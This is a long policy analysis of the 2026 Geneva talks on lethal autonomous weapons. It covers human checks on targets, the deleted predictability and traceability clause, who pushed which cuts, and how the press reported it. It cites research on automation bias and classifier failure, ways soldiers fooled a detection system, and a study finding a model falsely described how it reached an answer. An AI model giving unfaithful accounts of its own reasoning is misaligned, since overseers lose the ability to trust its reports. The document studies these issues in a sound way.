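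**A person must verify each target.** A drone that finds something sends an operator a picture and waits for approval. An operator who looks carefully will recognise the tractor and refuse. The five jammed drones can't send pictures, so they aren't allowed to attack, and at least one of the six vehicles gets through. If the column arrives all at once, one operator might also receive five pictures in a minute, which leaves twelve seconds to check each.

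**The commander sets limits in advance.** Before launch, the commander chooses the type of target, the area and the time, and studies recent reconnaissance pictures. All ten drones can then attack despite the jamming. They destroy the six vehicles and the tractor, and probably kill the farmer. Whether the attack was lawful depends on what the commander knew or should have found out, such as whether people were still working the fields or tests had shown that the software confuses tractors with armour. Reconnaissance is of limited help because a vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour can cross the area in under six minutes.

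Limiting the number of attacks would help a little. If intelligence reports indicate six vehicles, the commander could let the drones make six attacks before someone has to authorise more. This would cap the total damage, but the drones could still hit the tractor in one of those six attacks.

**Under the adopted text**, the commander must still obey the law and exercise control and human judgement, and the remaining measures point towards the limits just described. The text does not require anyone to look at the tractor before a drone hits it. Thursday's draft very probably didn't either, so the deletions would not have affected whether the farmer lived.

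They matter more if the software can change its own orders. Suppose the drones have found no armoured vehicles after twenty minutes, and the software adds supply lorries to the list of targets. The draft would have required a person to authorise such a change if it was material. Norway's account suggests that the adopted text no longer requires this. Attacking a civilian lorry would still be unlawful.

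The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would rule out the lorries as targets, but it would not protect the farmer, because the software mistakes the tractor for an armoured vehicle.

### Missiles and jamming

Singapore gave the clearest example of a weapon that can't wait for a person's approval. Its delegate said on Tuesday that threats in air defence arrive within seconds, and that an operator is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 15 kilometres away will arrive in 50 seconds, in which time a sailor might approve one interception but not twenty.

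This is a decisive objection to a rule that covers every weapon and every target. It applies much less to drones that hunt for vehicles near a village. Missile defence usually deals with a narrow class of objects in airspace that the crew is watching. An attacking drone encounters a far wider variety of things, many of them civilian, and it can often circle for another minute while a person checks the target.

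The objection about jamming is harder to answer. If a rule forbids drones to attack without a radio link, the enemy can easily disarm them by jamming the link, and an army that follows the rule will lose engagements to one that doesn't. The army could use unsupervised drones only where civilians are unlikely to be, but then it couldn't use them in towns, where much of the fighting takes place.

Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off an attack. It argued that an autonomous weapon might do better here, because its software could still abort when a person no longer can. That is an advantage if the software detects its mistake, but in the tractor example, the same software that chose the target would have to abort the attack.

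Even the ICRC told the group that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. It said the law does require people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. On this point the ICRC was closer to the American position than the public argument about "killer robots" suggests. The two disagreed about how much people must be able to do once the weapon is in the air. Pakistan captured the difference by distinguishing care from capacity. A commander can plan an attack carefully and still be unable to stop it when a school bus appears.

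### The argument from feasible precautions

The best legal argument for checking targets is that the law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If a drone has a working link and can circle for another minute, having a person look at its picture seems feasible, and an army that chooses not to look should have to explain why. Norway made a related point about the duty of constant care, which can require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

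This makes the duty conditional, which handles the earlier objections fairly well. If the commander set sensible limits before launch, it excuses the ship's crew with 50 seconds and the operator of a jammed drone, but not the operator who could have looked at the tractor.

Governments don't agree that the law already requires this. Israel told the group that IHL does not require a human determination in each use, and that people may exercise judgement beforehand through design and planning. The word "feasible" is also open to interpretation. A planner who buys drones without a camera link has made checks infeasible for years to come, so the duty would have to cover the weapon's design too. The clause on design and development, which might have helped with this, was also deleted in September.

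### How good the checks are

The usefulness of a human check depends on how attentive the person is. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, reduces that attention, and the draft had a paragraph on this bias. According to Wednesday's United Nations transcript, Mozambique asked states to reduce the risk "while preserving the quality of human judgement", and Ukraine wanted the paragraph to say "must".

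In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers images and asked them to decide whether the images showed enemies or civilians, and whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decision. They were right about 70 per cent of the time before hearing the robot and about half the time afterwards.

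Those volunteers were not soldiers, and deferring to a random adviser does more harm than deferring to a good one. But professionals can also be misled by bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such advice critically.

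Experience with AI may help somewhat, which is mildly encouraging for armies that train their operators well. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, who had led the update of the Pentagon's directive, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

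Human checks have failed in combat too. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

By one account, human checks on machine-picked targets in Gaza were a formality. In April 2024 the magazine +972 interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated people by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said a sample check had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man.

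At that speed, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The figures are open to dispute because the officers were anonymous and the magazine is critical of the war, but six people gave broadly consistent accounts.

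NV also took from the Post the figure of nearly 1,000 targets from the first day of the Iran war. That figure doesn't establish that US forces struck all of them, that Anthropic's chatbot found them unaided, or that nobody checked them. If a proper check takes one analyst an hour, a thousand checks in a day would need about 42 analysts working at any moment, which the US military could easily provide. If each check took twenty seconds, one analyst could finish them all in under six hours, so the total is consistent with either length of check.

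Both systems were also targeting aids, which fall outside the Geneva text as long as people make the final decision to strike. Their use in Gaza and Iran is evidence about how well people check a machine's suggestions, but it provides little evidence about what the deletion in Geneva will change.

Even a poor check can be useful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A tired reviewer who catches only 30 of the errors still prevents 30 unlawful or mistaken strikes. The reviewer may also reject some good targets, but that usually means a missed opportunity for the army, not a civilian death. As long as the reviewer can only veto strikes, the check can't add wrong targets to the list.

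Requiring a human check can make other things worse, though. A commander who believes that someone will catch the errors may accept less accurate software or a wider area. When a strike goes wrong, the person who had twenty seconds to object is easy to blame. Bangladesh and Nigeria seem to have had such checks in mind when they asked that human involvement not become procedural or nominal.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that agents built on large language models, which armed forces now use to combine data and analyse intelligence, pose a further and "potentially unmitigable" risk to human judgement. An officer who once compared a radar track with a photograph may now get a fluent summary based on the photographs an agent selected. Checking that summary at the end of the process would not show the officer what the agent left out.

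### Two attacks in Ukraine

The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), a summary of an article by its researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, reports two attacks in which no person made the final choice. In 2024, ten autonomous drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die this way. In a July strike on Zaporizhzhia, a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians.

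The Bakhmut attack resembles the example of the ten drones and shows what limits set in advance can mean in practice. Referring to the selected area, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." A manufacturer has reasons to exaggerate how well his product works, but if he was right, the choice of area determined who would be killed. A field at the front may contain no civilians, but it may well contain a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, and such an attack would kill him even though the law protects him.

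Having a person check a machine's targets protects people from the machine's mistakes, but not from an operator who means to kill them. At Zaporizhzhia, a check might have saved three lives if the operator had wanted to spare them, but that is a large assumption. In Kherson, Russian operators have repeatedly steered drones at civilians they could see on video, and a UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that these attacks amounted to crimes against humanity.

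Castellanos-Jankiewicz instead concludes from the two cases that the debate has focused too much on human control, and that the adopted text provides no solution for weapons that operate without it where nobody is watching. He wants enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that develop them. These measures would be useful whatever happens to verification, because some armies will send drones out of radio contact anyway. But liability applies only after people have been killed, and only if someone can establish what the drone did.

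### Who may change the limits

If a person can't check every target, human control depends mostly on the limits set before launch. Who is allowed to change those limits then matters a great deal, so the reported loss of the rule on mission parameters is more serious than it looks.

Several governments had objected to the rule. The United States called it problematic "from both a practical and legal perspective". Israel argued that a system may lawfully update itself within constraints people have already set, and wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. China feared that the rule might imply constant control during an operation. Turkey accepted the rule on the understanding that it still allowed navigation and self-protection.

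Turkey's reading resolves most of the practical complaint, because a drone that flies around a storm has not changed its mission. In den Bosch's word "material" suggests the same reading. Belgium thought the rule was, if anything, too loose. It said the draft would allow an employee of the manufacturer to approve a change, so it wanted to specify that the approver must be someone operating the system.

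Israel's alternative would forbid only what is already forbidden, and it would leave the software to determine whether a change is lawful. A commander who approves an attack on armoured vehicles in an empty field has judged only that attack. If the software then adds lorries to the targets or shifts the attack two kilometres towards a village, no person has judged the attack that takes place.

Jamming is also a much weaker objection to requiring human permission to widen a drone's mission than to having a person check every target. A drone that can't reach anyone could keep following the orders it already has.

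## Can autonomous weapons be required to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable?

When nobody checks each target, the limits a commander sets before launch protect civilians only if the weapon behaves as the commander assumed. One clause in the draft addressed this by saying that states should ensure that autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably, and that people can explain and trace what the weapons do. Human Rights Watch says the adopted report mentions none of these four ideas.

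The clause was only a recommendation, because it used the word "should". Norway said on Wednesday 2 September that this wording ought to reassure governments worried about new obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. Treaty negotiators might still have made the clause binding later.

### Four properties of one drone

Take a drone that patrols a road and attacks military lorries.

*Predictability* is how well people can foresee the drone's behaviour and effects in given conditions. For example, its crew might know that it ignores parked vehicles and mistakes one type of lorry for another at dusk.

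*Reliability* is how consistently the drone performs as intended. If it is meant to attack a particular army lorry and does so on 98 of 100 passes, it is reliable with that lorry. A drone with a broken camera that attacks every vehicle it passes is predictable but unreliable.

*Explainability* is how far people can understand why the software produced a result. Suppose the drone hits a milk tanker. Engineers can explain the attack if they can establish that the software classified the tanker as a military fuel lorry because of its round body.

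*Traceability* is how far people can follow a result back through records. The records might include the camera's last picture, the software version, the training images, and the name of the officer who chose the road. An army could have all these records and still not know why the software picked the tanker.

The United Kingdom thought some delegations had misunderstood "traceable". According to the United Nations transcript of Wednesday afternoon, its delegate said that in technical documents the word generally refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. The delegate found this so close to explainability that the text could refer to explainability instead. The milk tanker is a reason to keep both words, since good records are much easier to obtain than a good explanation.

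### The clause from December to September

The December 2025 version by the GGE on LAWS did not contain the four terms. In it, the group asked states only to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations, by testing it and training its operators. The group also recommended "understandable human-machine interfaces" in another paragraph, a modest form of explainability.

Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers raised the missing terms at an online consultation on 28 January. Stop Killer Robots called for the terms to be restored in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, and they returned in June.

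The July draft required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC viewed this requirement, together with the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, as putting into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

In den Bosch revised the clause in August, removing "adequately", which he considered ambiguous, and extending the clause to cover a weapon's effects as well as its operation. Under the new text, the three functions should operate in a predictable and reliable manner, and the weapon's functioning and effects should be predictable, explainable and traceable. On Wednesday he asked delegations to discuss these concepts instead of "remaining stuck in a discussion" about deletion, according to the United Nations transcript.

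He kept the clause in Thursday's revised draft and added explanations of what each concept meant here. One delegation commenting on the revised text called reliability, predictability and traceability "prerequisites", the United Nations transcript shows. Nobody mentioned the clause in the last public meeting, on Friday evening. Turkey, which had asked for a change to it on Wednesday, left the subject out of its long list of understandings. But Turkey was speaking only about the paragraphs agreed so far, according to the United Nations transcript, so the clause may still have been in dispute when the parties left for Room 3.

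### Pakistan's argument

Pakistan called the paragraph containing the clause the most important in that part of the text. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate argued as follows.

The draft called on people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would comply with the law. They can do so meaningfully only if they can anticipate how the system will behave (predictability) and it then consistently behaves that way (reliability). The draft also provided for individual accountability and for investigations of possible violations. After an attack, investigators can establish who was responsible and what went wrong only if the system is traceable and explainable. Pakistan therefore described the four concepts as the "load-bearing connection" between the paragraphs on human judgement and those on accountability.

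The first half of this argument is very hard to dispute. A commander who has no idea what a drone will do cannot weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. But the commander doesn't need certainty. A gunner can't say where a particular shell will land, but firing tables give the odds of its landing within a certain distance of the target, and that is enough to judge proportionality. For the patrol drone, the commander needs to know how often it makes mistakes and which conditions make them more frequent.

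The second half works better for traceability than for explainability. If the army has kept the camera's picture and a copy of the software, investigators can rerun the software on the picture and see whether it picks the tanker every time. They can also find out whether the army tested the software on tankers and whether the commander read the results. These findings could establish negligence even if no engineer can say what the software recognised in the picture.

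Many of these drones also destroy themselves when they hit their targets, and the camera's recording is lost unless the drone has already transmitted it, which jamming may prevent. A duty to keep records would then cover only what existed at launch, such as the software version, test results and mission orders.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Peru and others agreed with Pakistan. Italy added that understanding how a system reaches a result helps people find biases in it. Ukraine, which has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country present, defended only predictability and reliability. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said any responsible user must want them and called the clause "ordinary common sense".

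### What the objectors objected to

The critics disagreed about which of the words were the problem. On Wednesday they took the following positions, according to the United Nations transcript:

| State | Predictable | Reliable | Explainable and traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Delete | Not mentioned | Delete |
| Russia | Unclear without a definition | Not mentioned | Unclear without a definition |
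| United States | Leave out | Keep, as something to test | Leave out |
| Israel | Accept with "sufficiently", but not for effects | Accept with "sufficiently" | Delete |
| India | Willing to work on it | Willing to work on it | Reservations |
| United Arab Emirates | An "appropriate level", though the term has no agreed definition | An "appropriate level" | No agreed definition |
| Turkey | Restore "adequately" or similar | Restore "adequately" or similar | No separate objection |

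No delegation singled out "reliable" for removal. Russia even said that its own proposal on testing would help to ensure "the reliability of the systems".

Russia offered to help define the other three terms, either separately or within the clause. India said it did not know what "explainable" and "traceable" would require of a weapon's designers. It is reasonable for a government to ask this before agreeing to a clause, even an advisory one.

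Military lawyers already knew these words. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for its use of AI, including traceability and reliability. NATO's 2021 principles include "explainability and traceability" as well as reliability, and both the United States and Turkey are members. Russia could fairly reply that it never agreed to NATO's definitions. Norway answered that nobody can ever settle all interpretations of a concept. The law of war supports Norway's view, since governments have applied "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm for almost fifty years without agreeing exactly what either word means.

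The United States objected that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, so the paragraph needed a connection to the rules on attack. The premise is correct, since a pilot may lawfully fire a missile without knowing how its guidance chip works. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, gave the best reply that afternoon. According to the United Nations transcript, it conceded that predictability is not a separate requirement in any IHL treaty, but called it an "implicit operational necessity" because the rules on precautions and proportionality presuppose that attackers can foresee the effects of an attack. On that view, the connection the United States wanted already exists, and the text only had to state it.

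*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March Pakistan argued delegations should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, rather than whether its wording already appears in IHL.

Turkey and Israel objected to the standard the words might set. Turkey said absolute predictability is not realistic for systems that learn, and that nobody can guarantee it for any complex system, "human operated or otherwise". Israel thought that predictable *effects* suggested more certainty than the law demands. China wanted the terms removed so that the text would not interfere in states' domestic affairs, and did not discuss their meaning.

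Although India had reservations about "traceable", it proposed that states ensure "proper tracing and record keeping" of each weapon throughout its life, to keep autonomous weapons away from terrorists. This meant tracing where a weapon is rather than how it reached a decision, but an army that can log every drone's location can probably also log which software each one is running.

### A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time

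Turkey was right that nobody can promise perfection, so the practical question is how well an autonomous weapon must perform. A calculation with invented figures shows why a single test score can't answer that question.

Suppose the patrol drone's software correctly classifies 95 per cent of military vehicles and 95 per cent of civilian ones. One day the road carries 10 military and 190 civilian vehicles. On average, the software flags as military 9.5 of the military vehicles (95 per cent of 10) and 9.5 of the civilian ones (5 per cent of 190). If the drones attack whatever the software flags, half of their targets are civilian.

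On another road with 100 vehicles of each kind, the same drone, with the same test score, would flag 95 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones. Only one target in twenty would be civilian.

Suppose that dust on the first road reduces the software's accuracy with civilian vehicles to 90 per cent. It then flags 19 civilian vehicles, twice as many as before, while still flagging 9.5 military ones. Overall accuracy falls only from 95 to about 90 per cent, which might not alarm readers of the test report.

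To bring the civilian share of the targets on that road down to one in ten, the software would have to identify civilian vehicles correctly about 99.4 per cent of the time. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in a number of independent trials, its true error rate is very probably below three divided by that number. So the testers would need to show the software about 540 civilian vehicles without it making a mistake, then another 540 at dusk and another 540 in snow.

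Real errors are also less evenly spread than this. A classifier may identify cars almost perfectly but get one model of bus wrong every time. That is dangerous if nobody knows, but once testers have found the error, a commander can keep the drone away from bus routes.

The example supports Pakistan's view that reliability and predictability serve different purposes. Tests measure how reliable the drone is under test conditions, but a commander has to predict what it will do on a particular road, which also depends on the traffic. The example also gives some support to the American preference for measuring reliability, because the commander couldn't have done the calculation without a measured error rate.

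### Performance outside the test

The calculation assumed that the 95 per cent figure was correct. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program to the news site Defense One. Its developers had trained it on pictures of a single missile taken at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it pictures of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, while reporting about 90 per cent confidence.

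Civilian research has found the same weakness under controlled conditions. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new set of test pictures, following the procedure used for the well-known original as closely as they could. Image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures than on the original ones. For *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained software to identify from satellite images what buildings and land are used for. On images from later years, it was right about 53 per cent of the time overall and 32 per cent in Africa.

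Those models are old, and newer ones are better. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that a model trained on a much wider range of pictures closed up to three quarters of this kind of gap. But large models need more computing power than a cheap drone carries, though this is less of an obstacle every year.

An enemy, however, will look for conditions that the testers missed. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes how eight marines got past a system that engineers had spent days training to detect people. Two somersaulted across the open ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A test under fixed conditions can't measure how well a weapon will perform against people who are trying to fool it, such as soldiers who disguise military lorries as civilian ones.

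Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70 or 80 per cent, but people had chosen the targets. The software only had to keep the drone on its target when jamming cut the radio link. An autonomous weapon can therefore be very reliable at hitting a target and still be unreliable at choosing one. The clause covered both tasks, because it named identification and selection as well as engagement.

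Varella quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in February that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He was defending his company's position in a dispute with the Pentagon, and he was describing the models of that time. His remark is also weak evidence about the small vision systems that steer most attack drones. But few people know more about how large models fail, and he risked losing a contract by saying this.

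### Explanations and their limits

Engineers often explain an image classifier's output with a heat map, which highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most. For the milk tanker, the map might highlight the round body. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several of these methods by scrambling what the classifier had learned, which made its outputs worthless. Some of the heat maps hardly changed. Such a map can look convincing while showing almost nothing about how the classifier works, so an investigator who relied on it might blame the wrong cause.

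Researchers can now look much deeper into large language models, but only with considerable effort. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps one of Anthropic's models took to produce its answers. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one case, the model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it had reached the correct answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which was not how it had done the sum.

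A strict duty to make every attack explainable would therefore rule out most weapons that rely on machine learning. Some supporters of a ban might welcome that, but the clause's defenders at the talks generally didn't ask for it. France, which supported all four terms, said that "total explainability may not always be possible or necessary", according to the United Nations transcript. The United Kingdom wanted a weapon's behaviour to be explainable to those who decide on its development and use. A plain account of what the system responds to and where it tends to fail could be enough for them, and developers can often provide that from testing alone.

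### Realistic simulations

The wording of a separate clause on testing was also disputed. The ICRC wanted to keep the July version, which covered testing in "realistic and variable" operational environments. In den Bosch removed both adjectives in August. He explained that delegations had wanted to limit testing to simulations so that battlegrounds would not become testing grounds, and that it was unclear what made a simulation realistic.

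Russia proposed "simulations in the operational environment", which could mean a computer model of a battlefield or a trial on a real one. India supported the wording, but Brazil warned against any further change that might suggest testing in real operations, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC then offered a compromise under which simulations would, as far as feasible, be representative of the expected operational environment. Belgium, Singapore, Panama, Mexico and India liked it.

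Ireland, Australia and Mexico wanted the word "realistic" restored, and Ireland doubted that purely virtual simulations would be enough. The United Kingdom thought simulations might not always be necessary if other methods could establish how a weapon performs. Utrecht University was more concerned about the removal of "variable", which would allow a state to test a weapon in only a narrow range of settings.

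Judging by the technical evidence, "variable" was probably the more valuable of the two words. The Air Force's program would have passed a realistic test as long as the missile stood alone and was filmed from the side. Even the ICRC's compromise covered only the environment testers expect.

### Why no compromise survived

France proposed putting "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the terms, borrowing from the group's 2023 report. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported this, and Turkey, Israel, India and the United Kingdom wanted something similar. Norway was willing to consider the qualifier but thought it unnecessary, because nobody reading the clause in good faith would think it demanded certainty.

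Australia made "adequately" less vague by tying it to a purpose. Its delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement on which a lawful attack depends. Meeting that test would require a far better classifier on the road with 190 civilian vehicles than on an empty stretch of sea. A fixed standard probably could not account for that difference.

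The American proposal merged the clause with the one on testing. Under the merged text, states should, as appropriate, ensure that people can understand a weapon and use it in compliance with the rules on attack, by testing it "to assess the reliability" of its functions. This wording has the advantage that reliability can be measured. However, a state could assess a drone's reliability, find that half its targets are civilian, and still have done everything the testing part recommends. Only the general reference to the rules on attack would then count against using the drone. The proposal also contained nothing to help investigators after an attack.

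South Korea suggested moving the concepts to a separate paragraph, in which states would only be "encouraged" to pursue them. This would have kept all four words in the text for later negotiators while placing almost no burden on any state.

Even the American sentence evidently failed, at least in the form proposed on Wednesday, because the adopted report doesn't refer to reliability at all.

The compromises probably failed because each answered a different objection. A qualifier would have satisfied Turkey and given Israel much of what it wanted, but it wouldn't have defined "traceable" for Russia. Definitions might have satisfied Russia, but American lawyers would have had to check several new sentences against IHL. In den Bosch chose definitions on Thursday, and Russia first responded that it had not yet had time to study the new passages, according to the United Nations transcript. Neither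 approach addressed China's complaint about interference, and with hours left, deletion was the only solution that satisfied every objector.

Utrecht University had anticipated on Wednesday that the clause might be removed. It argued that the draft already covered much of the clause's substance elsewhere: predictability in the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate, reliability in the paragraphs on testing and bias, and explainability wherever the text called for people to understand a weapon. Only traceability was not properly covered, so Utrecht proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations saying that states should keep records "such as operational logs". No government took up the proposal during the rest of that meeting, and the next morning In den Bosch cut the investigations paragraph to its essentials.

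The rest of that fallback partly survived. The draft kept the requirement that people can understand a weapon, and Human Rights Watch doesn't list testing among the cuts. But the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects had apparently been removed too, leaving neither of the draft's two provisions on predictability.

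## How far the two delegations were responsible, and how the press told it

The Washington Post, as repeated by NV and IANS, lists the words "predictable" and "reliable", the reference to ethics, and the human check on targets picked by AI as what the United States and Russia removed. The list omits the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. It also omits the clause on design and development, even though both governments had asked to delete that clause more plainly than any other provision.

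### Who asked for each cut

The table shows what governments requested on each provision in the open debates, mostly on 1 and 2 September, what had happened to the provision by Thursday's draft, and what evidence there is for its final removal. The third column lists governments that only wanted different wording.

| Provision | Asked in public to remove it | Had reservations | In Thursday's draft? | Evidence for the cut |
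|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | Russia, Turkey, Israel | Canada, France, India, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Ukraine | No | In den Bosch announced it |
| International law beyond IHL | Israel, Turkey | Canada and the United Kingdom, in part | Probably narrowed already | Human Rights Watch lists it |
| Design and development | United States, Russia, Israel | Belgium, Mozambique, Norway, Spain, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Human Rights Watch lists it |
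| "Predictable", "explainable", "traceable" | China; the United States and partly Israel, through redrafts | Russia, India, United Arab Emirates and others | Yes | Human Rights Watch lists it; the Post says who did it |
| "Reliable" | Nobody | Turkey, Israel, India, United Arab Emirates | Yes | The same |
| Ethical considerations | Canada; Israel, as part of a longer cut | China, United States | Apparently | The same |
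| Assessment by a person, probably the Post's check on targets | Israel | China, United States | Apparently | Only the Post reports it |
| A person's approval for changed mission parameters | Israel, which offered a narrower rule | United States, China | Yes | Norway said so afterwards |
| Ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects | United States; Israel, in part | Russia, on wording | Apparently | Brazil and the ICRC said so afterwards |

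The case against the two governments is strongest on the design clause. Both asked in front of the whole group for it to be deleted. It was still in the draft on Thursday but was gone when the parties adopted the report. But Israel had also asked for this, and nobody has said publicly who insisted on the deletion in Room 3.

The case for holding the two delegations responsible is weakest for the manufacture paragraph. The American delegation didn't mention it on Wednesday, and In den Bosch removed it himself a day before the closed meeting. Governments that didn't want it deleted also had reservations. South Korea suggested dropping acquisition and transfer from it, according to the United Nations transcript. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon, Ukraine opposed removing whole paragraphs but asked whether this one was meant to work like the "never under any circumstances"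 bans in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. An account that lists this paragraph among the deletions made by two powers on the last night is wrong about both when it was removed and who was responsible.

Belgium had warned delegations in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", WILPF reported. Some of the weakening of the text came from the chair's search for wording that nobody would block, which he had begun long before the final Friday.

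### The narrowing that probably came from the chair

Human Rights Watch mentions the shift from international law to IHL right after blaming "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. But the United Nations transcripts suggest that the shift came from In den Bosch, who explained on Thursday morning that he had brought the new paragraph 34 into line with the CCW's preamble, which all parties had already accepted. He had just deleted the old paragraph 34, so the new one was the former paragraph 35, which contained the broad phrase "applicable international law, in particular IHL".

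The preamble refers to the rules of international law "applicable in armed conflict". In den Bosch used the same phrase when he summarised the adopted text for the preparatory committee on 8 September. So the change was very probably in his own public draft by Thursday and did not come from the closed meeting.

He was responding to pressure that came mainly from delegations other than the United States. Israel wanted the text to name only IHL, and Turkey had argued similarly. The United States kept "applicable international law, including IHL" in one of its own redrafts on Wednesday. One delegation had defended the broad wording because IHL "is not the only branch of international law that is applicable" in armed conflict, according to the United Nations transcript.

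### Ethics, reliability and unforeseeable effects

Canada made the only request on Wednesday aimed specifically at the reference to ethics. On Thursday, In den Bosch announced no change to that reference, and the Canadian delegate was "able to accept the text as presented", according to the United Nations transcript. If the reference was still in the text, Canada no longer needed it removed, and someone else must have pressed for the cut. The Post's sources say the Americans and Russians did, which is plausible.

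Russia did not mention ethics in its two long statements on Wednesday, but this means little because in den Bosch had asked delegations that morning to leave aside the paragraphs on human control, since they already knew each other's positions. Canada spoke about one of those paragraphs anyway.

The removal of the word "reliable" is harder to explain, since no government had publicly asked for it. The public record therefore doesn't independently support the claim that these two governments wanted the word out. This doesn't contradict the Post, because delegates could have dropped the word when they gave up on the whole clause.

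There is better public evidence of American responsibility for the loss of the ban on unforeseeable effects. The US delegate called the paragraph unclear and duplicative, and said on Wednesday that the United States did not support creating a new prohibition. Russia asked for a different verb and an addition about risks. Austria found the objections hard to understand. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the ban had been in the text for a long time and no delegation had questioned it. Panama wanted to keep the paragraph as drafted. For a military lawyer, this may be the most serious of the late cuts, because part of the paragraph restated existing law, though neither Human Rights Watch nor the Post lists it.

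### Two governments or a few

Judging by Wednesday's debate, the American delegation objected to somewhat more of the text that was removed after Thursday than the Russian delegation did. Russia had asked to delete more paragraphs, but In den Bosch had already dropped one of these, on manufacture, and cut back another, on investigations. The usual description of the two countries as equal partners hides this difference.

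It also leaves out the other objectors. China and Israel had each asked for deletions, and India had reservations about some of the same terms. None of the three was among the fifteen governments that reacted to the new draft before lunch on Thursday, and only Turkey spoke at the short public meeting on Friday evening. They may have accepted the Thursday text by then, or they may have been relieved to leave the arguing to larger delegations.

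Accounts of who was responsible vary accordingly. Human Rights Watch referred to countries "including" the United States and Russia. The Express Tribune paraphrased Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots as blaming the United States, Russia "and their allies". According to the United Nations transcript, Austria, which could attend the closed meeting, said that "a few delegations" had brought changes at the last minute, which suggests more than two.

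The diplomatic sources who spoke to Reuters on Friday afternoon, before anyone knew how the session would end, named only the United States and Russia as proposing late changes. Together with the Post's account, this makes it likely that the two led the final round of cuts. Most of the Thursday text would probably have survived if both had accepted it, since Israel or China would then have had to hold up the report without either of them. The evidence supports "led" but not "removed", which suggests that the two acted alone. Other governments had asked for several of the same cuts, and every party had to let the result pass.

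### The first reports

On 5 September, the Dutch government and the press described the outcome as an agreement. Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen wrote that "128 states have reached consensus" and that the Netherlands had "helped shape" an important step. The news agency AFP reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune in Pakistan and Citizen Digital in Kenya ran the AFP story under the same neutral headline.

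Consensus among the convention's 128 parties doesn't show that all 128 governments attended, let alone that they all liked the text. AFP also wrote that UN member states would decide in November whether to move towards a treaty, but only the convention's parties could decide that, and more than sixty UN members have not joined the convention.

The American and Russian role was already public three weeks before the Post's article. A Reuters report on the outcome, carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, mentioned opposition "from states such as the United States and Russia", and AFP included van Rooijen's accusation. But both put the agreement first and the objections further down. The critics in AFP's report could not point to a missing sentence, because the text was not yet public.

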